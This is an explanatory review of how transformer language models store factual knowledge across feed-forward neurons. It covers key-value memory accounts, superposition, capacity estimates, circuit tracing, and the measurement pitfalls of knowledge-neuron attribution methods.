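# How factual knowledge is distributed across neurons in transformer language models

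## What a fact, a neuron and storage mean in a transformer

The transformer is the neural network architecture behind nearly all current language models. Training on large amounts of text teaches a model facts as well as grammar and style, so it can continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris" without looking anything up. What it has learned is in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and for several years researchers have tried to work out which weights a particular fact depends on. Some experiments suggest that a fact depends on a handful of units, others that it depends on large numbers of units across many layers. The results conflict partly because the models differ, and partly because people use "fact", "neuron" and "stored" to mean different things.

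Most of this research treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). The same triple can be worded in many ways. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, count "Paris is located in" and "Paris is situated in" as two prompts for the same fact. Triples are useful in experiments because a researcher can keep the relation and swap the subject, or keep both and change only the phrasing. They fit ordinary prose less well, because the link between two entities can be too involved for a one-word relation. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, took their facts from Wikipedia pages, so they define a fact more loosely, as a proposition about an ordered pair of entities.

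### From text to prediction

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer (often called an MLP). Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and researchers call the running total at a token position the residual stream. After the last block, the model uses the final vector to score every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, a high score for a token such as "Paris" can come from one layer or from small contributions by twenty, and the final vector alone is not enough to tell which.

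Attention layers carry information between token positions, while feed-forward layers process each position separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews evidence that recall happens mostly at the subject's position. In "The capital of France is", feed-forward layers at "France" add associated information to that position's residual stream, and attention layers later copy the relevant part to the final position, where the model predicts the next token. Attention layers also contribute some facts from their own weights, so a search confined to feed-forward layers can miss part of the recall.

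This literature mostly studies two families of transformer, encoders and decoders. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an encoder. Each position can draw on words to its left and right, and the model learns by filling in blanks, so researchers test it on sentences with the object blanked out. Llama and GPT are decoders, in which each position can draw only on earlier ones, and they learn by continuing text. This difference affects what a neuron can respond to. The vector at "France" can reflect the word "capital" anywhere in the sentence in BERT, but only if "capital" came first in a decoder. Much of the early neuron research used BERT, as did early dense retrievers (models that find passages by comparing vectors), whereas recent work mostly uses decoders.

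### The feed-forward layer as a key-value memory

A feed-forward layer consists of two linear maps with a nonlinear function f between them. Leaving out bias terms, its output for an input vector x is a sum:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Each term of the sum is one neuron. The vector kᵢ comes from the first linear map, and its dot product with x is large when x points in a similar direction. The function f then acts as a filter; the common choice ReLU, for example, turns every negative number into zero. What comes out is a single number, the neuron's coefficient, and the layer multiplies the vector vᵢ from the second linear map by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. If kᵢ · x is 2, the neuron adds 2vᵢ. If it is −1, the neuron adds nothing. (A few studies also count the outputs of the second linear map as neurons, which changes their totals.)

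Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the first map as a set of keys and the second as a set of values. On this reading, each key detects a pattern in the text so far, and its value promotes the words likely to follow. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits the original transformer paper of 2017 with having already noted the formal resemblance to a key-value memory. A standard neural memory normalises its coefficients to add up to one, so a larger coefficient for one entry leaves less for the others. A feed-forward layer has no such step, so thousands of neurons can contribute at once, which allows a fact to be spread across many of them.

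Geva and colleagues tested what the keys and values contain in a 16-layer language model from 2019 with 247 million parameters and 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 training passages that produced the highest coefficients and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Keys in the lower layers tended to respond to a particular last word, and keys in the upper layers more often to a topic, such as television shows. To test the values, the researchers converted each value vector into a ranking over the vocabulary and checked whether the top word was the one that followed the key's strongest example. The match rate was close to zero in the first ten layers and rose to about 3.5% near the top. That is far above chance (0.0004%), but the great majority of neurons still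 can't be read as a simple rule that a certain pattern predicts a certain word.

The same experiments are also evidence against the idea of one memory slot per fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least about 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single neuron in it. When a neuron did have the same top-ranked word as its layer, that word was often a very common one such as "the" or "of". The inputs were ordinary Wikipedia sentences, so the experiments did not test factual recall as such, but they show that neurons in that model normally contribute jointly to a layer's output.

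Geva and colleagues expected the key-value account to hold for BERT but did not test it. The search for "knowledge neurons" in BERT, which Vijayakumar (2023) reviews in *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers*, assumed that it did. Many newer decoders use a gated version of the layer called SwiGLU, in which the coefficient is the product of two detectors, (gᵢ · x) · Swish(kᵢ · x), where Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Gating allows negative coefficients, so the same neuron can either raise or lower a word's score. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, still treat the layer's output as a sum over neurons in such models. They examined models including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, both from 2024, and found individual neurons about as interpretable as the features that separately trained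 networks extract from the same layers. The neuron therefore remains a reasonable unit of study, though a neuron can have a clear meaning without any fact depending on it.

In an idealised example from Beckmann and Queloz, a neuron's key matches the combination of "Golden Gate" and "Bridge", and its value points partly towards each of "in San Francisco", "opened in 1937" and "designed by Joseph Strauss". Real neurons are seldom this tidy, because networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Even the idealised neuron can be described in two ways, as storing all three facts or as merely recognising the bridge.

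### Content, access and influence

A model holds a fact's content if its weights suffice to produce the fact's object under at least some conditions. It has access to the fact from a given prompt if that prompt leads it to produce the object. A component influences the answer if altering the component changes the output. Researchers have used "stores" for all three, but experiments show that they don't always occur together.

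A model's answers alone can reveal a gap between the facts it contains and the facts it can recall. Calderon and colleagues built a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked 13 models about each fact in several ways. They call a fact "encoded" if the model usually completes it correctly when given either the original passage up to the missing entity or a question placed in that passage. They call it "known" only if the model usually answers all four stand-alone questions correctly, two asking for the object and two asking in reverse for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. The size of that gap depends on the definitions, since failing one of the four questions makes a fact unknown, and a hundred words of context may help a model guess, though the researchers tried to screen out guessable facts. Their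 method examines answers and not weights, so it cannot locate the content, but it does show that a wrong answer is not proof that the content is missing.

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that respond consistently to one entity, whatever the prompt says about it. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, they found an early-layer neuron that responds to Barack Obama. When they multiplied its activation by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump barely changed. They call such neurons access points. The neuron may identify Obama for later layers that supply his spouse or birthplace, in which case it would affect the recall of many facts while storing few of them. The effects were weaker in the other six models they tried.

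Influence is the easiest of the three to measure and to over-interpret. Suppose a neuron promotes city names in general. Switching it off would make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is", although the neuron carries no information about France. Hase and colleagues found a related mismatch in GPT-J, a 2021 model, between a layer's measured influence and how well editing that layer worked. They scrambled the subject of a prompt, restored the internal values from the unscrambled prompt at selected layers, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back. This is a form of activation patching called causal tracing, which earlier work had used to decide where to edit facts. They then overwrote the same facts by editing one layer at a time. Across 652 facts, the tracing result for a layer explained 1.6% of the variation in how well an edit worked, while the choice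 of layer explained 94.7%.

Successful edits also don't reliably show where the original fact was stored. The average edit reached more than 96% of the maximum score at every layer the researchers tried except the last, so a new answer can be inserted at almost any layer. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) caution more generally that a strong causal effect may mark an important step in a distributed process without revealing a storage site.

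### Concentrated, distributed and redundant storage

A fact can also be spread out in several senses. It can depend on many neurons within a layer, or on several layers that each add a little to the residual stream. The model may also recall it from many wordings, which is separate from how many neurons are involved. One neuron might serve every phrasing of a question, or each phrasing might rely on a different one. Counting the active neurons for one prompt cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

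A toy model for a single prompt gives precise meanings to concentrated, distributed and redundant storage. Each neuron contributes a number towards the correct answer, and the answer appears when the contributions total at least 3. In case A, one neuron contributes 4, so storage is concentrated. In case B, four neurons contribute 1 each. Storage is distributed because no neuron can produce the answer alone. In case C, eight neurons in two groups of four contribute 1 each. Either group can produce the answer without the other, so storage is redundant as well as distributed.

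| What the researcher switches off | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4: answer appears | 4: answer appears | 8: answer appears |
| One neuron | 0: answer lost | 3: answer appears | 7: answer appears |
| Two neurons | – | 2: answer lost | 6: answer appears |
| One group of four | – | 0: answer lost | 4: answer appears |
| Both groups | – | – | 0: answer lost |

Single-neuron ablation, which switches off one neuron at a time, identifies case A immediately. In B and C, the model still gives the answer after every such test. A researcher who stopped there might conclude that none of the neurons matters, or might correctly suspect that the fact is spread out but be unable to tell whether a backup exists. Recording the total instead of the answer helps only a little. Each removal lowers the total by exactly 1, which is a quarter of the total in B and an eighth in C. But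 eight neurons with a threshold of 6 would also show a drop of an eighth, and neither half of them could produce the answer alone. Telling whether a backup exists therefore requires removing neurons together.

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces the difficulty to a standard puzzle about causation. Two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. Taking away one rock changes nothing, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause. In a variant, the second mechanism has an effect only when the first fails, so ablation finds the first but misses the backup unless the first is already disabled. Mueller recommends testing sets of components, and also activating components that would otherwise be off. In the toy model, starting with all neurons off, activating one neuron gives the answer in case A but not in case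 B, and activating each group in case C by itself reveals the redundancy. Testing sets is difficult because there are so many. A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs and nearly 12 trillion groups of four.

How often real models resemble case C is an empirical question. Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had found backup mechanisms of the second kind in language models, but had not demonstrated simultaneous causes that are each sufficient on their own. He wrote that effects in neural networks are often additive, so each component's contribution can be measured.

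The choice of intervention can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a distributed fact look concentrated. Yona and colleagues multiplied the Obama neuron's activation by −3, which reverses and triples its contribution rather than just removing it. Applied to one neuron in case B, the same operation subtracts 3 from the 3 that the other neurons contribute, and the answer disappears. Yona and colleagues also activated a neuron where its entity was absent, which gives separate evidence on whether one neuron is enough.

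The wording of a question complicates this further. Suppose one phrasing activates only the first group in case C and another activates only the second. Each prompt alone would then look like case B, and switching off the first group would make the model fail on the first phrasing but not the second.

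## How many facts can share the same neurons

In case A of the toy model, a single neuron was enough to produce the answer. If every fact had its own neuron, a model could hold no more facts than it has neurons. BERT-base has 12 blocks with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each, or 36,864 in total, and it also needs neurons for grammar and everything else it has learned.

Giving each fact its own neuron would also waste parameters. Each neuron in BERT-base has a key vector and a value vector, both with 768 numbers, so each fact would take up 1,536 parameters. Specifying one city out of 200 takes less than 8 bits of information. Experiments on capacity (discussed below) suggest that transformers can store about 2 bits per parameter, and at that rate 1,536 parameters could hold nearly 400 facts of that size. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) accordingly argue in *MLPs are Hebbians* that accounts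 in which individual neurons store facts cannot explain how efficiently language models store them.

So facts must share neurons. This doesn't settle how many neurons each fact depends on or how a model distinguishes facts that use the same ones.

### More directions than dimensions

Part of the answer is superposition, the overlap between the directions that represent different features (properties of the input). In two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When all the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners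 of a pentagon.

The drawback of this arrangement is interference. The arrows, labelled A to E in order, point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If the network reads each feature by taking the dot product of its current vector with that feature's arrow, the readings are as follows.

| Features actually active | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
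| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only A is active, B and E also show weak readings. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying ReLU removes them and leaves only A. The same filter also works when A and B are both active. It fails when A and C are both active, because it removes both of their readings and leaves only B, which is inactive.

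Errors of this kind occur only when two or more features are active at once, so they are less common when features are sparse. If each of five features is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in about 8% of cases. Facts suit this scheme well because a typical prompt involves very few of the facts a model holds.

Real models also have far more than two dimensions. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Two random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of BERT-base's residual stream, typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.04, compared with 0.31 or 0.81 in the pentagon. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far their results would generalise from tiny networks to real ones, so the pentagon is better taken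 as a demonstration that superposition can happen than as a description of BERT.

### Facts as sums in an associative memory

An associative memory stores pairs of items so that one member of a pair retrieves the other. The simplest version is a single matrix. Give each input i (say, "capital of France") a vector eᵢ of length 1 and its answer a vector uᵢ. The outer product uᵢeᵢᵀ is a matrix that turns eᵢ into uᵢ, and adding up the outer products for all N pairs gives one matrix that holds them all:

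W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + … + u_N e_Nᵀ

Multiplying W by the first input vector gives

W e₁ = u₁ + (e₂ · e₁) u₂ + … + (e_N · e₁) u_N

The first term is the right answer, and the others are cross-talk from the other facts. If the input vectors are perpendicular, every dot product between them is zero and recall is perfect, but the matrix can hold only as many pairs as the vectors have dimensions. With nearly perpendicular vectors it can hold many more, but each extra pair adds a little noise.

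A rough calculation shows how errors grow with the number of stored facts, N. Suppose the vectors are random and have d dimensions, and score each candidate answer by its dot product with W e₁. The right answer scores about 1. A wrong answer scores about √N/d in size, because its score is the sum of N terms of about 1/d each, with random signs. For d = 768 and 10,000 facts, a typical wrong score is 0.13 and the highest of 10,000 is typically about 0.5, so the right answer usually scores highest. With 100,000 facts, those figures rise to 0.41 and around 1.8, and most answers will be wrong.

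Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) made this reasoning rigorous in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. They proved that a matrix with d² parameters can store a number of pairs proportional to d², up to logarithmic factors, if the vectors are random and no two inputs share an answer. They also proved that a feed-forward layer with m neurons can store a number proportional to m × d, again up to logarithmic factors. No method can do much better, they showed, because recording which of M possible answers belongs to each of N inputs takes N log₂ M bits.

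Nichani and colleagues construct a feed-forward layer with random key vectors, in which each neuron's value vector is a weighted sum of the answer vectors for every stored fact. Each fact is therefore spread across the whole layer instead of having its own neurons, which is about as distributed as storage can be. Their proof shows only that such weights exist, but they also trained small layers by ordinary gradient descent and found that capacity grew at the predicted rate.

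Attention layers can also store facts. Nichani and colleagues designed a task in which a one-layer transformer has to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and produce the right answer. They proved that either the attention weights or the feed-forward weights can store the facts, as long as the attention layer is large enough to pick out the relevant tokens. In their experiments, trained models with smaller feed-forward layers could still answer almost perfectly if they had more attention parameters.

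### Layers built to store facts

The logarithmic factors in these proofs are large. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the guarantee for Nichani and colleagues' layer involves the twelfth power of the logarithm of the number of answers. With natural logarithms and 10,000 answers, that factor, taken literally, would multiply the parameter count by several hundred billion. The layer performs much better than that in practice, but the guarantee provides little information about models of realistic size.

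Dugan and colleagues designed a layer that needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the earlier design in tests. An encoder turns each input into a short code, and a linear decoder expands the code into a full-sized answer vector. The code's length grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. When the answer vectors are well separated, the number of parameters grows at the theoretical minimum rate. Layers trained by gradient descent needed about 20 times fewer parameters than this new design, so it reproduces how capacity grows with size but doesn't fully explain why trained layers need so few parameters.

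A simplified version of their encoder spreads each fact across a smaller share of its neurons than the fully distributed layer above. Each input is an ordered pair of different items out of d. The encoder has a block of d neurons for each number in the code, and each input activates one neuron per block. With 100 items and a code of, say, 20 numbers, the encoder would have 2,000 neurons and could handle 9,900 facts. Each fact would use 20 neurons, and each neuron would serve 99 facts. Facts share neurons in both designs, but each fact depends on only 1% of the encoder's neurons, compared with every neuron in the distributed layer. Storage can therefore be efficient at very different degrees of concentration, and only experiments on trained models can show how concentrated their facts are.

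A layer inside a transformer also has to cope with imperfect inputs, because the attention layer that supplies them lets in some noise from other words in the prompt. Garcia and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Dugan's, therefore studied the margin by which the right answer beats its closest rival. For evenly spread vectors, they proved that a layer of their own design with m neurons, d dimensions and F facts has a margin of at least

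1 − C √(F log F / (m d))

where C is a constant. The 1 is the signal and the rest is cross-talk. Adding facts without adding neurons shrinks the guaranteed margin, and once the margin is small, a slightly noisy input is enough to tip the layer into a wrong answer. In their experiments, a layer that answered every clean input correctly still made mistakes inside a transformer until its margin was clearly above zero. Dugan and colleagues had found a similar trade-off, in which packing facts more tightly made a layer harder for the rest of the transformer to use.

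Sharing may also help explain why editing many facts at once is hard. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on invented facts about books and their authors, then changed 10% of them. The best existing editing method scored 0.550 on a measure that penalises both failed edits and damage to other facts. Replacing the entire feed-forward layer with one trained on the revised facts scored 0.999. All these results come from single-layer models, and nobody has yet extended the analysis to large pretrained ones.

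### How much a parameter holds

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity directly by training models on biographies of up to 20 million fictional people. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender at random. Because they knew the number of options for each attribute, they could calculate the exact amount of information per person, which was 47.6 bits, not counting the name. They then used the probabilities a model assigned to the names and attributes, ignoring the words in between, to work out how many bits it had learned.

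Models based on GPT-2, with between 1 million and 500 million parameters, stored a peak of at least 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. Depth and width made little difference. Even models with no feed-forward layers got close to 2 bits per parameter with 1,000 appearances, which agrees with Nichani and colleagues' finding that attention weights can store facts. With 100 appearances, however, removing those layers cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.

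The smallest standard GPT-2 model has the same number of layers and the same width as BERT-base, so it also has 36,864 feed-forward neurons. It has about 124 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models learned a dataset almost perfectly as long as it contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. At that limit, a model of this size could learn the names of about 4.2 million people and 25 million facts about them, or nearly 700 facts per neuron. BERT-base surely holds far fewer, because it learned from ordinary text, in which many facts are rare. Uninformative text can also reduce capacity. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models that saw each fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge when seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk. Still, the calculation shows that a model with 36,864 feed-forward neurons can hold millions of facts.

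Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher capacity. They trained GPT-style models on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how many fewer bits it took to encode the training data using the trained model. The total reduction grew with the amount of data and then levelled off, and they took the plateau as the model's capacity. It averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision increased capacity by less than 10%.

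The two estimates differ mainly because they count different things. With random sequences, every bit the model saves counts as memorised. With the biographies, the model also has to learn English sentence patterns and how to connect a name to an attribute across many different phrasings, but Allen-Zhu and Li's measure does not count this learning. They also checked that models could answer questions about the biographies, whereas a memorised random sequence need only be recoverable in its original order. The 2-bit estimate is more relevant to factual knowledge, but it is closer to the maximum under favourable training than to a typical value.

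Other study designs give different estimates. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted Morris and colleagues' approach to very small transformers and randomly labelled examples, and obtained 0.78 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Allen-Zhu and Li, by contrast, estimated that 7 billion well-trained parameters could hold more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. These two estimates cover different collections of knowledge and make different assumptions about training, and a figure in bits per parameter means little without those assumptions.

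### Tracing athletes to their sports

Even if facts share neurons, it might still be possible to work out how a trained model retrieves them. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) attempted this with a deliberately narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays. They studied Pythia 2.8B, an open decoder released that year. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone is enough to identify the basketball player, so the model has to combine the tokens of the name before it can retrieve his sport.

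The researchers made good progress at the level of layers. They extracted five feed-forward layers from the model and showed that these could turn the combined vectors of a name's tokens into the right sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes. This gave them a small network that performed real factual recall without their having trained it.

The researchers could not explain how the model's neurons looked up the facts. They proposed several simple mechanisms and ruled some out by experiment, but judged that they had mostly failed in their larger aim, to reverse-engineer the lookup. Their failure doesn't prove that the facts were in superposition, since they could also have missed a tidy but unfamiliar mechanism. But it shows that researchers can narrow a fact's recall down to a few layers and still be far from knowing what each neuron contributes.

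### Neurons or learned features

Whether a fact looks concentrated also depends on whether we count neurons or directions. Suppose four neurons always contribute equally to recalling a fact. We can correctly say that the fact has four contributors if we count neurons, or one if we count directions, because the neurons' combined contribution lies along the single direction (½, ½, ½, ½).

Researchers look for such directions in several ways. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A transcoder uses a similar dictionary to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer. Matrix factorisation breaks a table of activations from many prompts into a smaller number of recurring patterns. Beckmann and Queloz describe a result from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, in which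 a sparse autoencoder found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in different languages. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text in which it identified itself as the bridge.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this approach to facts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", the model needs two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Their method, from the accompanying paper *Circuit Tracing*, replaces the feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder and traces how its features influence one another and the final answer. The researchers found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin.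 When they suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

This recall can be drawn as a short chain of features. The same computation may still involve many neurons, possibly in several layers, because a single feature of a cross-layer transcoder can write to more than one layer. The diagram also simplifies the features, since "Texas" stands for a group of related features that the researchers put together by hand. The transcoder only approximates the layers it replaces, so the California experiment, which the researchers ran on the original model, is more convincing evidence than the diagram.

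Any pattern of activity can be described as a single direction if one picks the direction afterwards, so finding one direction for one prompt is not evidence of concentration. The finding becomes informative when the same direction appears across different prompts and changing it changes the answer predictably. Neurons have the advantage that researchers don't have to choose them. Elhage and colleagues point out that the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes neurons natural units within a feed-forward layer, unlike the individual coordinates of the residual stream.

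The choice of units matters most when comparing experiments. If a feature is spread evenly over 1,000 neurons, switching off one neuron will hardly affect the answer, but switching off the whole feature may remove it completely. One researcher could therefore report that no single neuron matters for the fact, and another that a single feature controls it, without contradiction.

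## How the concentration of a fact is measured

Most researchers estimate how many neurons a fact depends on by scoring every feed-forward neuron for its contribution to one answer and counting the neurons with high scores. A low count suggests concentrated storage. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard scoring method, which was developed on BERT. Several steps in this method involve choices that can greatly change the count even if the model stores the fact in the same way.

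### Scoring a neuron

The method needs a single number to explain. Dai and colleagues gave BERT prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and used the probability of the correct answer, "Dublin". They then varied one neuron's activation (the coefficient that multiplies its value vector) from zero up to w̄, the activation the neuron actually has on that prompt. Its attribution score adds up how the probability P responds along the way:

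Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

The derivative inside the integral, or gradient, is the rate at which the probability changes as the activation rises, which is why the method is called integrated gradients. Calculating the integral exactly is impractical, so Dai and colleagues approximated it with a Riemann sum, averaging the gradient at 20 evenly spaced points and multiplying the average by w̄.

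Using only the gradient at the neuron's actual activation would be simpler, but the resulting score can be badly wrong. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 and the probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), where a is the activation. The probability is then 99.3%, and the curve is almost flat there, so multiplying the gradient by 5 gives a score of only 0.03. Setting the activation to 0 would lower the probability to 50%, so the neuron's real contribution is 0.49. Integrated gradients with 20 steps gives 0.46.

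When only one neuron varies, the exact integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in probability from switching that neuron off. As with single-neuron ablation, every neuron involved in a fact can therefore score zero if the neurons can fully back each other up.

A neuron's score can change if other neurons are scaled with it. Suppose eight neurons contribute 1 each to an output that rises with their total until it reaches 4 and then stays flat. Scaling one neuron alone moves the total only from 7 to 8, where the output is already flat, so each neuron scores zero. If all eight are scaled together, each scores 0.5, and the scores add up to the full output of 4. Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds on average to process a fact with nine prompts. Scoring BERT-base's 36,864 neurons separately would have taken over 6 million gradient calculations in that time, so their program presumably scaled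 many neurons at once. Comparing scores from two studies therefore requires knowing which neurons each study scaled together.

The starting point can also be something other than zero. For decoders, *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses a version whose baseline replaces words in the prompt with an end-of-text marker. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on every text, a zero baseline credits it with everything it adds to the answer, while the end-of-text baseline gives it no credit.

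### Scaling activations or weights

Reichman and Heck (2024), in *Dense Passage Retrieval*, applied the method to BERT before and after DPR training, which turns it into a pair of encoders that match questions to passages. They printed the same formula but defined w as a neuron's weight instead of its activation.

In simple cases, the two versions agree. A neuron in BERT-base has 768 incoming weights, which make up its key vector. If the layer used ReLU and had no bias terms, multiplying the key vector by α would also multiply the activation by α, so the scores of the 768 weights would add up to the score of the activation. BERT has bias terms and uses GELU, a smoother function, so the sum only approximates the activation's score.

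The bigger difference between the two versions is which token positions they cover. Dai and colleagues looked at each neuron's activation only at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer. A neuron uses the same weights at every position, so scaling them changes its activation throughout the text. A weight-based score therefore includes the neuron's effects at other words, such as "capital" or "Ireland", and on a long passage it combines effects at a hundred or more positions.

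Reichman and Heck also counted the outputs of the second linear map (768 per block in BERT-base), so those totals belong in a separate column.

*Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning* (Yao, Wang and Zuccon, 2025) repeats and extends this analysis, but its printed formula omits the leading factor w. Without it, the integral gives the average gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to the neuron rather than how much the neuron contributes. Suppose one neuron has a value of 4 and an average gradient of 0.1, and another has a value of 0.5 and an average gradient of 0.8. Both contribute 0.4, but the printed formula would score the second neuron eight times as high as the first. The paper describes its method as the standard one, so the error may be only in the printed formula.

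### Thresholds and refinement

Nearly every neuron has some effect on the answer, so researchers need a cut-off. Dai and colleagues kept neurons whose score was above 20% of the highest score for the same prompt. Reichman and Heck used 10% and cited Dai and colleagues for the procedure. Yao and colleagues also used 10% for BERT models but 1% for Llama models, where they found it gave the clearest trend.

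Some of the neurons that passed might respond to a prompt's grammar or to a particular word rather than to the fact, so Dai and colleagues wrote several prompts for each fact and kept only the neurons that passed on a large enough share of them. The required share started at 70%, and they raised or lowered it in steps of 5 percentage points for each relation (such as "capital of") until the average fact had between two and five neurons.

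The final average, 4.13 neurons per fact, is therefore partly a result of the tuning. Dai and colleagues got 3.96 when they applied the same procedure to a much cruder score, each neuron's activation without gradients. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) also counted neurons before this tuning, with the required share fixed at 70%, and found an average of about 0.2 neurons for one relation and more than 10 for another. Tuning would bring both relations into the range of two to five and hide this fifty-fold difference.

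Reichman and Heck deliberately skipped the refinement because they wanted to know how training changed the overall pattern of activity, and a model processing a question uses all of its neurons, whether or not they are specific to a fact. That is reasonable for their purpose, but their counts don't measure the number of neurons per fact. For example, if DPR training made BERT more sensitive to question words, the number of above-threshold neurons could rise without any change in how BERT stores facts.

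A small replication in *Darkness Visible* (2026) suggests that such general-purpose neurons can be common. It scored neurons in one layer on 20 prompts with different answers, including "Paris" and "Jupiter". Eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, so they weren't specific to one fact. Switching off each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average.

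Refinement might not have removed those eight neurons. A neuron that passes on every prompt will also pass on every paraphrase of one fact, so researchers need to compare different facts as well. Dai and colleagues did this and found that two facts with different relations shared only 0.09 neurons on average. Refinement can also remove too much, because it relies on all phrasings of a fact using the same neurons. If each phrasing had its own, refinement would discard them all.

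### When the highest score changes

Another weakness of setting the threshold as a share of the highest score is that a change in one neuron's score can sharply raise the count. Suppose one neuron scores 10 and eight others score 0.9. With a 10% threshold, the cut-off is 1.0 and only one neuron passes. If the highest score falls to 5 and the others stay the same, the cut-off falls to 0.5 and all nine pass.

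| Measure | Highest score is 10 | Highest score is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons above 10% of the highest score | 1 | 9 |
| Top neuron's share of the total | 58% | 41% |
| Participation ratio | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| Gini coefficient, nine neurons | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Gini coefficient, same nine plus 36,855 zeros | 0.9999 | 0.9998 |

The contributions are more even in the second case, but a researcher who saw only the counts might conclude that eight more neurons had begun to contribute.

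Reichman and Heck repeated their counts with five other thresholds, from 0.5% to 30% of the highest score, and reported the same overall trend. This check would reveal the problem in the example, where the count changes only for thresholds between 9% and 18%. But if the smaller scores were spread over a wide range, a fall in the highest score would raise the count at almost any threshold. Reporting the highest score along with the count would help to separate the two explanations.

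The participation ratio, which needs no threshold, is the square of the sum of the scores divided by the sum of their squares. If k neurons contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, the ratio is exactly k, so researchers can read it as an effective number of neurons. For the first column, it is 17.2² / 106.48, or 2.8. The ratio moves gradually when a single score changes, and adding neurons with zero scores doesn't affect it. Researchers must decide how to handle negative scores, since scores of 10 and −10 would cancel and give a ratio of zero. They can use absolute values or leave out neurons that lower the answer's probability, but these are different measures.

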